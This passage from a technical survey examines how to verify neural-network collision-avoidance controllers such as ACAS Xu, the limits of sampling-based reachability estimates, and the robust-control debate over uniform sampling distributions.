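Developers of real systems estimate such reductions with encounter models, which are probability distributions fitted to recorded traffic. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes models based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of each model generates the initial speeds, altitudes and positions, and another generates how they change from one moment to the next. The models preserve dependencies, such as that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. When air traffic control guides both aircraft, a model can generate their paths jointly, because the controller's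 instructions make the paths depend on each other.

The main safety score is the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, the ratio in earlier simulations was about 1/8 if one aircraft has the system and 1/62 if both have it and follow its advisories. Katz and colleagues note that the risk ratio is an internationally accepted safety metric. For very rare collisions, they recommend importance sampling, the reweighting method that Uesato and colleagues used.

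Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in simulated encounters with sensor noise. An earlier version of the networks had a fault that raised the average collision probability to 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, and this result led them to improve the training data. After that change, the final array of 45 networks had a collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ in 10 million encounters, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table.

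The case for the risk ratio is stronger than Bak and Tran's counterexamples might suggest. No advisory system can be safe against every intruder, because a faster aircraft that keeps turning towards the own aircraft can catch it. A worst-case safety claim that allows such intruders is false for every design, so it cannot help designers choose between them. Designs can be compared by their risk ratio, which also includes two important factors that the backward search leaves out, sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders. In Sheikhi and Bak's simulations, an intruder that turned constantly raised the collision rate from 0.0008% to between 0.04% and 0.06%. Designers must also limit unnecessary alerts, which can distract pilots and reduce their trust, and to do this they need some estimate of how often each kind of encounter occurs.

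But a system can have a good ratio and still cause collisions, as Bak and Tran point out with the tail chase. Suppose 100 out of a million encounters would end in a collision without the system. If the system prevents 95 of these and causes three new ones, eight collisions occur and the ratio is 0.08. A system that prevents 92 and causes none has the same ratio. A regulator may care about the difference, especially if a particular group of aircraft bears the new risk.

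The score also depends on the quality of the model. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little data for new types of aircraft, so developers have to rely on expert knowledge. This is a particular concern for unmanned aircraft.

### Closed-loop analyses since 2022

Other researchers have proved parts of the original system safe without rounding. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) examined the five networks for aircraft at equal altitude, including the switching between them, and proved every chosen scenario safe. These scenarios allow only a small uncertainty in the initial position, a few hundred feet according to Sheikhi and Bak. Bak and Tran's collisions start outside these scenarios, so they do not contradict the proofs. Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that verification tools could not yet handle the full operating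 range. No tool could prove the current networks safe over that whole range, because the collisions are real. The remaining task is to map which parts of the range are safe.

Teuber and colleagues did this kind of mapping for larger networks of VerticalCAS, with intruders in level flight. They analysed the original networks and listed every region of inputs that leads to an unsafe advisory. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but unsafe for each of the six stronger advisories, one of which had 49,428 unsafe regions. In one example, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. The analysis starts from any state that still allows a safe response, with any previous advisory, so VerticalCAS may never enter some of these regions in an ordinary encounter.

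Switching between networks remains difficult for general tools. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) notes that three established tools did not support the closed loop of VerticalCAS. Its method first determines which advisories can occur from a given start, which rules out five of the nine networks over a large part of the state space. VerticalCAS still represents the ACAS X family among the twelve problems in the 2026 competition for closed-loop tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

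In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compare HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks with the score tables at every grid point. They store the points where a network gives the wrong advisory, at most 3% of the grid in their best designs. The aircraft checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it. The system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, which no random test could establish, but it may disagree between grid points. It also keeps any fault in the table. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

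## A star-shaped initial set and the parts that probability overlooks

An estimate can leave out a thin region, such as those behind the ACAS Xu collisions, and still satisfy a coverage claim, but it may then be far from the true reachable set. Liu and colleagues studied how far. Their opening experiment has no controller and no disturbance. A state (x, y) moves according to

x′ = x², y′ = 0,

where the prime denotes the rate of change. A run that starts at x₀ is at x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t, so it speeds up as it goes and escapes to infinity at t = 1/x₀.

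The runs start from either a disk or a star of about the same diameter. In the extended version of *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) describe the star as a round core, with two thirds of the disk's radius, and five 15-degree corners. The rightmost initial state escapes at t = 1/3, so it must lie at x = 3. They stopped batches of 50 to 5,000 runs at t = 0.32 and measured the Hausdorff distance between the sampled end states and the true reachable set. This error was larger for the star than for the disk at every batch size, and it fell more slowly as the batches grew.

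Suppose the disk has radius 1 and centre (2, 0), and the star's tips touch its edge, with one tip pointing right. By t = 0.32, the right edge of the core has moved from 2.67 to 18, and the tip has moved from 3 to 75. The part of the right-hand corner that sticks out of the core makes up 1% of the star's area. An estimate that leaves out this part but is otherwise exact misses 1% of uniformly drawn runs, yet its Hausdorff distance from the true set is 57, more than three times the estimate's width.

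The end states have a similar gap. The region to the right of x = 2.95 contains 0.022% of the star's area and 0.67% of the disk's. The probability that no run in a batch of 500 starts there is 89% for the star and 3.5% for the disk. Runs that start in this part of the star end between 53 and 75, so a typical batch from the star misses at least the last 22 units of the reachable set.

### Conditions that tie probability to distance

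If some reachable state is more than r away from an estimate, the estimate misses the whole ball of radius r around that state and all the probability in it. A small violation probability can therefore rule out such an error, but only if every such ball holds at least a known amount of probability. The conference paper by Liu and colleagues guarantees this minimum with conditions on the initial set, the dynamics and the sampling distribution.

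Every point of the initial set must lie in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, which follows from a condition on the set's complement called positive reach. No ball of fixed size fits into the tip of a spike. The conference paper describes the condition as ruling out inward cusps and thin parts. The extended version states more exactly that corners cut into the set are allowed, but any outward corner, even that of a square, violates the condition. A small disk centred on a smooth edge has about half its area inside the set, while one centred on a tip of the star has only 1/24 inside. At a cusp, where the two sides meet at an angle of zero, this fraction shrinks towards zero as the disk gets smaller.

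Liu and colleagues require the dynamics to have a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Two runs that start a distance d apart are then at most e^(LT)·d apart at time T, which limits how much the dynamics can stretch distances. The system x′ = x² has no such constant on the whole plane. By t = 0.32, it has stretched small distances near x₀ = 3 by a factor of 625.

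The sampling density must be at least ρ times the uniform density throughout the initial set, for some ρ between 0 and 1, so giving every region some chance of a sample is not enough. Liu and colleagues tested this with a disk of radius 1 and the stretching system x′ = 2x, y′ = 0. They drew initial states from a uniform density and from two densities that fell to zero at the edge, one as the square of the distance from it and the other as the fourth power. After a million runs, the mean error of one estimator was 0.007 for the uniform density, 0.06 for the square and 0.18 for the fourth power. With the fourth power, halving the radius of a neighbourhood on the edge makes a sample 64 times less likely to land there.

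### From the probability of a ball to a number of runs

Let n be the number of state variables and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. The local mass bound states that every ball of radius r around a reachable state has probability at least

Γ(r) = ρ · (r / (2e^(LT)R))ⁿ,

as long as r is at most e^(LT)r₀. To prove it, trace the centre of the ball back to its initial state. All runs that start within s = e^(−LT)r of that state end in the ball. Because the initial state also lies in a ball of radius r₀ inside the initial set, a ball of radius s/2 fits into both the set and this neighbourhood. It takes up a share (s/2R)ⁿ of the initial set's volume, and the sampling distribution gives it at least ρ times that share.

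This turns a coverage claim into a claim about distance. If an estimate's violation probability is below Γ(r), no reachable state is more than r away from the estimate. For n = 6, LT = 1, R/r = 10, R/r₀ = 4 and ρ = 1, the desired accuracy is a tenth of the initial set's radius, and Γ(r) is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Certifying a violation probability that small with 95% confidence would require about 8 × 10¹⁰ holdout runs without a miss, and the analyst would first have to find an estimate that good.

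Liu and colleagues also calculate how many runs suffice if the estimate only has to contain the sampled end states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state is within r of the estimate if

N ≥ (1/ρ) · (4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · [ ln (8e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ + ln(1/δ) ].

The proof covers the reachable set with balls of radius r/2. Comparing volumes shows that (8e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ balls are enough. A run ends in any given ball with probability at least q = Γ(r/2), so all N runs miss that ball with probability at most e^(−qN). Multiplying this by the number of balls bounds the probability that some ball stays empty, and the condition on N makes the product at most δ. If no ball is empty, every reachable state shares a ball with an end state, so the two are within r of each other. In the example, with δ = 0.05, this takes about 6 × 10¹³ runs.

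The formula limits only how far a reachable state can be from the estimate. The Hausdorff distance also depends on how far the estimate extends beyond the reachable set. That distance is zero if the estimate is just the end states, and h if it is a union of balls of radius h around them. A convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the end states, fills in holes and the gaps between separate parts.

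For the opposite direction, Liu and colleagues prove that if

N < (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ · ln(1/(2δ)),

every method of estimating the set from the end states has an error above r, with probability greater than δ, for at least one system that meets the conditions. In the example, this lower bound is about 7 million runs.

The proof uses two initial sets, each the same large ball with one small hole in a different place. The dynamics x′ = Lx enlarge everything by e^(LT), after which each hole has a radius of slightly more than 2r. The two reachable sets are then more than 2r apart, so no estimate can be within r of both. We can tell which set a batch of runs came from only if some run starts where the other set has its hole. In the example, each run has about a one in 6.3 million chance of starting there. With fewer than 7 million runs, more than a tenth of batches contain no such run. The estimate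 from such a batch is the same for both sets and therefore wrong for at least one.

Filling in both holes would be a harmless error for safety, because it only adds states. The extended version replaces the holes with two pointed tips, and each set lacks one of them. An estimate that omits a tip can leave out reachable states.

In the example, the conference paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 8 million, although the paper says they match up to logarithmic factors. They do grow in the same way as r shrinks. Most of the gap is a factor of 2³ⁿ⁺¹, which is constant for a fixed dimension but about 500,000 for n = 6. For a broader class that allows corners, the extended version's lower bound is about 460 million in the example, and the paper states that the remaining factor, 2·4ⁿ, is exponential in the dimension. Even the weaker lower bound rises quickly with n, from 7 million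 with six state variables to 46 trillion with twelve.

### Corners and converging runs

The original conditions exclude the star, and even a box of initial states. The extended version replaces r₀ with κ, the smallest fraction of a small ball that lies inside the initial set when the ball is centred at a point in the set. For a square, κ is 1/4, and for the star it is 1/24. The required number of runs is roughly proportional to 1/κ, so a sharp corner raises the number of runs needed for a given accuracy but does not change the rate at which the error falls with N. In tests with a disk, a square and triangles of equal area, the error fell roughly as N^(−0.46) to N^(−0.49). At 100,000 runs, a triangle with a tip of 7.5 degrees had 1.7 times the disk's error. For a cusp, the error fell more slowly, as N^(−0.34).

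The extended version also replaces L with a constant μ that bounds how fast two runs can move apart and is negative if all runs approach each other. One test system spirals inwards with μ = −1, but has L = 4.12 because of its rotation. Over two units of time, a bound based on L allows the error to grow 3,800-fold, while the measured error fell to 13% of its initial value. Liu and colleagues needed about 30,000 runs at the start and about 100 at T = 2.75 to bring the error down to 0.03 in 95% of trials. A controller that makes runs converge can therefore make its reachable set much easier to sample.

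Convergence does not help when the samples entirely miss a separate part of the initial set. When Liu and colleagues started the same system from nine small squares far apart, the number of runs levelled off at 45 for a time. By then one run was enough to cover a square, but each of the nine squares still needed its own run.

### A robot arm in four, six and eight dimensions

Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. Each joint has an angle and a velocity, so the states have 4, 6 and 8 dimensions. A conventional controller tracks a slow reference movement for one second, and the estimate is the convex hull of the end states.

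They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling of initial states. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) adapted the adversarial method from attacks on image classifiers. After a first batch of runs, the adversarial algorithm computes the centre and spread of the end states. It shifts each initial state in the direction that drives its end state away from the centre, measured relative to the spread. If the shift takes an initial state out of the initial set, the algorithm moves it back in. It then runs the simulation from the shifted states and adds the new end states to the estimate.

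If the error is proportional to a power of the number of runs, a plot of error against runs on logarithmic axes is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. A slope closer to zero means the error falls more slowly as the number of runs grows.

| State dimension | Uniform, conference paper | Adversarial, conference paper | Uniform, extended version | Adversarial, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
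| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | −0.333 | −0.422 |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | −0.253 | −0.287 |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | −0.216 | −0.234 |

The extended version used a full box of initial states, whereas the conference paper had rounded off the corners. It also used a simplified adversarial step that does not need derivatives of the simulator. The conference paper's slopes imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform runs in four dimensions and 65 times as many in eight. With adversarial sampling, the factors are 7 and 23. The worst-case theory's slope of −1/n gives factors of 16 and 256, so the arms are easier than the worst case.

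The slopes in the conference paper are steeper under adversarial sampling in every dimension, which does not quite support its conclusion that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Under both adversarial and uniform sampling, the slopes flatten as the dimension grows. At 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% for the two-, three- and four-joint arms. With only three runs, it did slightly worse than uniform sampling for the two larger arms, probably because the samples crowded into a few extreme directions.

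### Limits of the lower bound

The lower bound does not apply to adversarial sampling. Its proof multiplies the probabilities that single runs miss the informative places, which requires independent runs from one distribution. An adaptive method uses earlier end states to choose new initial states, so it might find those places sooner. The arm experiments suggest, but do not prove, that higher dimensions remain harder for such a method.

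The theorem also assumes that the estimate depends only on the end states. The two balls with holes move under the same dynamics, and an analyst who knew the initial set would know where the hole was. In most verification problems the analyst does know the initial set, because the problem specifies it. The extended version acknowledges that the theorem does not cover methods that use both the initial set and the dynamics. The lower bound applies to methods that fit a shape to the end states and use nothing else, as in the published quadrotor example.

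Both papers also assume that the initial state alone determines the end state. This is true of a closed loop without disturbances, but not if the thrust or the wind can follow any signal within its bounds. Each initial state then leads to many end states, and a lower bound on the density of initial states is no longer enough to bound how likely each end state is, because that also depends on how the analyst samples the signals.

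One could treat the disturbance values as additional inputs and sample them together with the initial state. For a drone with two state variables and a new wind value ten times a second, a one-second run then has 12 uncertain numbers, so the relevant dimension is 12 instead of 2.

### The height of an unlikely violation

Dietrich and colleagues make a related argument that also applies when the analyst knows the set of inputs. Suppose the inputs fill the unit ball in d dimensions, and let h(x) measure by how much the run from input x violates a requirement. The requirement could be to stay inside an estimated set, and h is positive only if the run breaks it. The analyst knows that h has Lipschitz constant L and is positive on at most a fraction ε of the ball. The worst violation can still be as large as

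L · ε^(1/d).

To prove this, let h(x) = p − L‖x‖, a cone with its peak p at the centre of the ball. It is positive where ‖x‖ < p/L, a smaller ball that takes up a fraction (p/L)^d of the volume. Setting this fraction equal to ε gives p = L·ε^(1/d).

For L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the peak is 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.1 in six and 0.32 in twelve. It grows because a region with the same tiny share of the volume can be wider in higher dimensions. If the twelve uncertain numbers in the drone's run were scaled to fill the unit ball, a test could show that only one run in a million violates the requirement, and the worst violation could still be almost a third of the ball's radius.

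For uniform sampling from a unit ball, the local mass bound guarantees that an estimate with violation probability ε misses no reachable state by more than 2e^(LT)·ε^(1/n). The Lipschitz constant here is e^(LT), so this upper bound is only twice the height of the bump. A much tighter conversion from probability to distance would need further information about the system.

Dietrich and colleagues use the bump to explain what de-randomization, their term for turning a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one, requires. To ensure that no violation exceeds γ, we need ε to be at most (γ/L)^d. The ε from a holdout test of M runs falls at best in proportion to 1/M, so the test needs on the order of (L/γ)^d runs. For L = 1, γ = 0.1 and d = 12, that is on the order of 10¹² runs.

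The analyst can instead simulate a run from every point of a regular grid of inputs and enlarge the result by L times the distance between an input and its nearest grid point. This removes both layers of probability but still takes on the order of (L/γ)^d runs. Dietrich and colleagues cite a classical result from optimisation showing that any algorithm using only L and function values needs this many. The result includes algorithms that choose each new point based on earlier values, so even adaptive sampling needs a number of runs exponential in d for some systems.

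They conclude that there is little middle ground, since removing one layer of probability is about as demanding as removing both. The analyst must also know L, and with that kind of knowledge can often compute a sound over-approximation directly. Where sampling is acceptable at all, they see few cases in which certainty would justify these demands.

This is a worst-case argument over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. A particular controller may have no such bump, but a modest number of simulated runs cannot rule one out. An analyst who can use the system's equations may avoid needing so many runs, as with interval propagation for the twenty-step sum.

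### A padded convex hull around a neural controller

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) requires a Lipschitz constant. Lew and Pavone had earlier taken the convex hull of sampled end states and proved that it approaches the hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows, but they had no result for a finite number. If the true set is convex, the sampled hull always lies inside it, so a safety check that uses the hull can miss reachable states. The newer method adds a margin of width *a* around the hull, and the padded hull contains every reachable state with a stated confidence. This removes the violation probability and leaves only the chance of an unlucky batch of samples.

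The theorem requires a known Lipschitz constant L for the map from initial to end states. It also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the initial set, so the analyst needs to sample only the initial set's boundary. The probability of failure is at most the number of balls of radius a/(2L) needed to cover that boundary, multiplied by the probability that all the samples miss one such ball.

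Lew and colleagues applied this to a neural network with two layers of five neurons that controls a system with two state variables. The initial set is a square with sides of 0.5. With a = 0.02 and L = 1, at most 101 balls cover its perimeter, and each sample has a probability of at least 0.01 of landing in any given ball. The probability of failure after M samples is therefore at most 101 · 0.99^M. This bound falls below one in 10,000 at M = 1,376, which the paper rounds up to 1,400.

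In their comparison, the sampled hulls were closer to the true reachable sets than the sets computed by ReachLP, a sound method, and took less time to compute. ReachLP's sets also widened over a run of nine steps, while the sampled hulls did not accumulate error in this way. However, ReachLP's guarantee needs no samples and no separately supplied Lipschitz constant.

The small number of samples does not contradict Dietrich and colleagues, because the perimeter of a square is one-dimensional and the method estimates the convex hull, which ignores holes and dents. By the same calculation, a six-dimensional box with sides of 0.5 would need about 10¹¹ samples for the same margin, confidence and L.

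Lew and colleagues assumed L = 1, rather than computing it, because the controller stabilizes the system. But two runs of a stable system can move apart before they eventually settle. In this system, the position p becomes p + v + u/2 and the velocity v becomes v + u. For any u, the new value of p − v/2 equals the old value of p + v/2, so some differences between states cannot shrink in the first step. The lowest constant possible for any controller in that step is therefore 1. The rule u = −p − 1.5v brings every state to zero in two steps, but its constant for the first step is 1.25.

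The guarantee is sensitive to this value. If the true constant were 2, the bound on the probability of failure after 1,400 samples would be 18% instead of less than 0.01%, and the analyst would need about 2,900 samples to restore the original confidence. Nothing suggests that the padded hulls in the experiment missed anything, but the stated confidence depends on a constant that nobody had checked.

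Lew and colleagues suggest computing L once in advance with a formal method, or estimating it from samples. A network with ReLU activations is linear on each of many regions, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any of them. Their sampling method evaluates the slope at random points and keeps the largest value. This value is certain to be correct only if at least one point lands in every region, and the bound on the probability of failure depends on the volume of the smallest region. If a steep region takes up a millionth of the volume, 100,000 uniform samples will all miss it with a probability of about 90%, and the resulting margin may then be too narrow.

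## The attempt to justify uniform sampling in robust control

Control theorists had to choose a sampling distribution long before anyone used neural networks as controllers. In robust control, they design one controller for a family of systems whose parameters (a mass, say, or a spring constant) may lie anywhere in a box around their nominal values. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *Variable Robustness Control*, trace the field's worst-case tradition to the 1980s, when the main concern was stability and a compromise on risk was hardly acceptable. By the 1990s, theorists had shown that several key problems of this kind are NP-hard, and some researchers began to sample the box instead. Sampling requires a distribution, but the box specified only bounds. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, quote the folk rule for such cases: "When in doubt, use the uniform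 distribution."

### The least favourable density in a class

The same two researchers had already looked for conditions that make the rule correct. *The Uniform Distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) allows a class of distributions instead of choosing one. Each parameter qᵢ is a deviation from a nominal value and lies within known bounds ±rᵢ. The parameters must be independent, and each density must be symmetric about zero and must not rise as the deviation grows. Uniform, triangular and truncated normal densities all qualify, but a density concentrated at the two bounds does not.

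The class of distributions comes from manufacturing. In the 2002 survey's example, a factory aims to make 50-microfarad capacitors and produces values between 30 and 70. The values are as likely to be too high as too low, and large errors are rarer than small ones. The class is an ambiguity set, but it isn't defined by distance from a reference distribution.

Call the parameter values for which the system meets its requirement the good set. Suppose this set is convex, so that it contains the line between any two of its points, and symmetric, so that it contains −q whenever it contains q. Then no density f in the class F gives the good set a lower probability than the uniform density does:

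min over f in F of Pr_f(q is good) = Pr_uniform(q is good).

Suppose a system has one parameter q between −1 and 1 and works when |q| is at most 0.9. The probability that it works is 0.90 under the uniform density, 0.99 under the triangular density, and 0.998 under a normal density with standard deviation 0.3, cut off at the bounds. No density in the class gives less than 0.90, because each is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals from −t to t, which correspond to horizontal slices of the area under it. Under each of these uniform densities, the system works with probability 1 if t is at most 0.9, and 0.9/t otherwise. Since t is at most 1, these probabilities are all at least 0.9, and so is their average.

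With several parameters, the intervals become boxes. Cross-sections of a convex symmetric set are largest at the centre, so widening a box in any direction adds cross-sections no larger than those it already has. So the good share never rises as the box grows and is lowest for the full box.

The twenty-step sum shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail outside the class. The disturbance sequences that end within ±8.3 form a convex symmetric set, and independent uniform draws fall in it with probability 99.9%. By the theorem, every other density in the class gives at least that probability. But with coin tosses between −1 and +1, 4.1% of runs end outside the interval, and with one uniform draw held for the whole run, 58% do. Neither case is in the class, because coin tosses put all their weight at the bounds and held draws are not independent.

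Symmetry is the less important of the two conditions on the good set, because dropping it at most doubles the bound on the probability of a miss. Suppose the set is convex but off-centre, and uniform draws miss it with probability ε. Keeping only the good values whose mirror images are also good leaves a convex, symmetric set that uniform draws miss with probability at most 2ε. Every density in the class therefore misses this smaller set, and hence the original set, with probability at most 2ε.

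### A thin strip near the nominal value

Without convexity, the uniform density can be far from the worst in the class. Suppose two parameters, q₁ and q₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the system fails whenever q₁ is between 0.05 and 0.06. If the parameters are uniform over the square, 0.5% of systems fail, so an analyst who samples this way could correctly report a failure probability below 1%. The class also includes the distribution of a factory whose parts stay closer to nominal, with q₁ uniform between −0.06 and 0.06. The failure interval covers a twelfth of that range, so 8.3% of the factory's systems would fail.

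Barmish and Lagoa's truncation principle covers such cases. Whatever the shape of the good set, the worst case over the class can be found among uniform densities on smaller boxes around the nominal point. This follows from the same slicing argument, which uses convexity only in its last step. The analyst then has to search over the size of the box in every direction.

Lagoa and Barmish did this for a circuit whose output voltage must stay below a limit and whose two capacitors have uncertain values. Uniform draws over the full ranges, 0.94 and 3.8 microfarads wide, gave a 31% chance of exceeding the limit. A grid search found that the chance rose to 51% when the capacitors stayed within 0.17 and 0.275 microfarads of the centres of their ranges. Grid search was feasible with two parameters, but the survey notes that it becomes intractable with many.

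In another of their examples, the least favourable density keeps some parameters fixed. Three resistors in a ladder network may deviate from nominal by 80%, and the other six by 10%. The expected gain is highest, at 0.186, when the three resistors with the wide ranges stay exactly at nominal and the other six vary uniformly. It is 0.155 when all nine vary uniformly.

The survey also describes a way to avoid the search. For each uniform draw q, a sound method checks the entire box between the nominal point and q, and counts q as a success only if every point in the box is good. Up to sampling error, the share of successes is a lower bound on the probability of the good set under every density in the class. This bound holds because if a point passes, so does any point with coordinates moved closer to nominal, and the uniform density is again the worst for sets with this property.

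Lagoa and Barmish tested this on a polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients. Kharitonov's theorem, which settles the stability of a whole box of polynomials by checking only four, guarantees stability for deviations below 0.021. With deviations of up to 0.03, 99.951% of uniform draws were stable, and 99.936% passed the stricter test, a difference of only 0.015 percentage points. With the thin strip, every draw beyond the strip would also fail the stricter test, so only 52.5% of draws would pass, although the true worst case over the class is 91.7%.

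### Uniform draws as a measure of volume

Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness analysis*, objected that good sets are generally not convex and symmetric. They also stressed that a probability means little without a reason for choosing the distribution. The failure probability is zero if the distribution avoids the bad set and one if it avoids the good set.

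Bai and colleagues' first criterion compares distributions by how well they measure an unknown set. Suppose an analyst knows only that the bad set takes up 1% of the interval from −1 to 1. Under a triangular density, the probability of such a set ranges from 0.01%, if it lies at the two ends, to 2%, if it lies in the middle. Under the uniform density it is always 1%. The uniform density therefore gives the lowest maximum and the highest minimum probability. Bai and colleagues concede that this is not surprising, since the optimal distribution is the one that defines "volume". If an analyst measured size differently, another distribution would be optimal.

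The other criterion is that the largest sampled value of a function should be close to its true maximum, for every function with a given Lipschitz constant. A density that falls below the uniform one somewhere can need more samples to find a peak there, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the uniform density needs the fewest. Their proof does not account for peaks near the edges of the box, where part of the surrounding neighbourhood lies outside it, so a density that is slightly higher near the edges can do better. Their conclusion is still a sound rule of thumb, and it agrees with the later result of Liu and colleagues that thinly sampled regions dominate the error.

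The numerical example of Bai and colleagues also contains a thin unstable strip. Four parameters vary between −0.5 and 0.5, and the system loses stability at q₁ = 0.01, only 2% of the way from nominal to the bound. All 4,603 uniform draws were stable. Bai and colleagues concluded, with 99% confidence, that the unstable set takes up at most 0.1% of the box, and that accepting this risk enlarges the permitted box by a factor of more than six million. The statement about volume is correct, but a system built close to its nominal values would operate very near the point where it loses stability.

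### Wind speed and wind energy

Volume also depends on which quantity the analyst chooses as the uncertain parameter. Suppose the wind speed lies between 0 and 20 metres per second. The kinetic energy in a cubic metre of air is proportional to the square of the speed, so the same bounds describe an energy between 0 and 400 in suitable units. If a learned controller fails in nearly calm air, below 1 metre per second, the probability of failure is 5% when the speed is uniform and 1/400, or 0.25%, when the energy is uniform. A coverage claim with ε = 0.01 is therefore false for the first distribution and true for the second, although both use the same bounds. If the controller instead fails above 19 metres per second, the probability is 5% with uniform speed and 9.75% with uniform energy.

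Physics gives no reason to prefer either choice. The wind's force on a drone depends roughly on the square of the wind speed, while the distance the wind carries the drone depends more directly on the speed.

Lagoa and Barmish give an example in which the same problem affects an average. A spring has a stiffness k between 0.2 and 0.8, and a slowly varying unit force moves it by about 1/k. The mean displacement is 2.31 if k is uniform and 2.00 if k follows a narrow normal density around 0.5. One can equally describe the spring by its compliance, 1/k, which lies between 1.25 and 5. If the compliance is uniform, the mean displacement is 3.13. The largest displacement is 5 in every description, because changing the variable does not change which springs are in the set.

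Barmish and Lagoa's class of densities does not remove this dependence. A density that is symmetric about a wind speed of 10 is not symmetric in energy, where the nominal value of 100 is far from the middle of the range. The analyst has to know in which variable deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely. A manufacturer may know this for capacitors, but it is harder to establish for the initial states of a drone.

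### Twenty dimensions

When points are drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional ball, a fraction 1 − 0.9ⁿ of them falls in the outer tenth of the radius. This is 10% in one dimension, 27% in three and 88% in twenty. Critics call this concentration near the boundary a surface effect and argue that it overstates large deviations, which makes a system look less robust than it is. For a system that fails whenever the deviation exceeds 95% of the radius, and only then, uniform sampling in twenty dimensions gives a failure probability of 64%. Choosing a random direction and a uniformly distributed radius gives 5%.

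Both of these distributions fit a second class in the 2002 survey, for uncertainties that are not independent. In this class all directions are equally likely and the density does not rise with distance from the centre. The uniform density is the least favourable in the class if the good set is star-shaped, which means that shrinking a harmless deviation never makes it harmful. A defender of uniform sampling can therefore reply that the density is meant to be pessimistic, but this pessimism may lead an engineer who has good reason to expect small deviations to reject a good design. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, point out that the designer generally does not know how fast the density falls, and that robustness depends critically on this.

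When the good set is not star-shaped, the failure rate may be higher in a smaller ball than in a larger one, so the analyst must check every radius up to the bound. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of runs this takes by reusing draws from larger balls that fall inside smaller ones. For 20 parameters and radii from a tenth of the bound up to the bound, their method needs on average fewer than 48 times as many runs as a single radius, however many radii the analyst checks.

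In high dimensions, uniform draws are extreme in overall size but not in direction. In a ball of dimension 20 and radius 1, the sum of the coordinates can reach √20, or 4.47, but its standard deviation under uniform sampling is 0.95. As in the twenty-step sum, almost no draw comes near the maximum, where all the coordinates are equal. Uniform sampling can therefore overstate the risk for a system that fails under any large deviation and understate it for one that fails only under a particular combination of coordinates.

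### The exchange between Campi and Willems

In 2010 the control theorist Marco Campi published *Why Is Resorting to Fate Wise?*, a defence of randomized methods. His slides on the same theme, *Randomization in Systems and Control*, start from an estimation problem in which an analyst wants an interval for an unknown quantity, with a certificate of reliability, without assuming anything about the measurement noise. No deterministic algorithm can provide this, but a randomized one can produce an interval whose probability of being correct is known exactly, whatever the noise.

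Campi emphasises that this probability is artificial. It comes from the random sampling in the algorithm, which the analyst controls, so it does not depend on a model of reality. He contrasts this with a Bayesian approach, in which a distribution describes the situations that the system will meet, and a poor model undermines the result.

This is a strong argument for the confidence 1 − β, one of the two probabilities in a coverage claim. The confidence concerns the randomness of the analyst's own draws, so no fact about the wind can make it wrong. But the violation probability ε depends on how someone chooses to weight the possible systems. In Campi's control example, the output variance is below 1.16 for all but 1% of systems, and that 1% depends on the chosen weighting. Campi and Garatti say the probability may express how likely situations are, or only how much importance the designer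 attaches to them.

They also explain why a designer might accept such an exception. Shrinking every range of a ten-dimensional box to 70% leaves out 97% of its volume. The cases that spoil performance often lie in a long, thin region with little volume, which Lagoa and Barmish compare to an icicle, so leaving out only that region can bring the same benefit at a small risk. In this literature, the thinness of bad regions is a reason to relax the requirement, but for the ACAS Xu collisions, which also lie in thin regions, it is a reason not to rely on sampling.

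Jan Willems, also a control theorist, replied in *Probability in Control?* He does not object to randomized algorithms in cryptography, game theory or numerical integration. But robust stability, by definition, means stability for all values of the uncertain parameters, and he thinks randomization has little to offer for that goal. For example, he doubts that a design known to be stable with probability 0.1 is better than one whose probability of stability is unknown, when neither is robustly stable.

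Willems also wants a physical basis for every probability. If it is a relative frequency, some mechanism must produce stable frequencies, and if it is a degree of belief, someone must explain where the numbers come from. He struggles to imagine an engineer who knows how often each system occurs in a family but cannot measure the one at hand. Mass production may be such a case. A manufacturer can measure a sample of motors and then install the same controller in every drone, because tuning each one would cost too much. But this supports using a distribution fitted to the measured motors rather than a uniform one chosen for lack of data.

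As a compromise, Willems suggests that a device can come with certificates of good performance under benchmark conditions, even if those conditions never occur in practice. A coverage claim under a uniform distribution fits this description well. Engineers can use it to compare two controllers on equal terms, but not to estimate how often either will fail in use.

### When the worst-case design carries more risk

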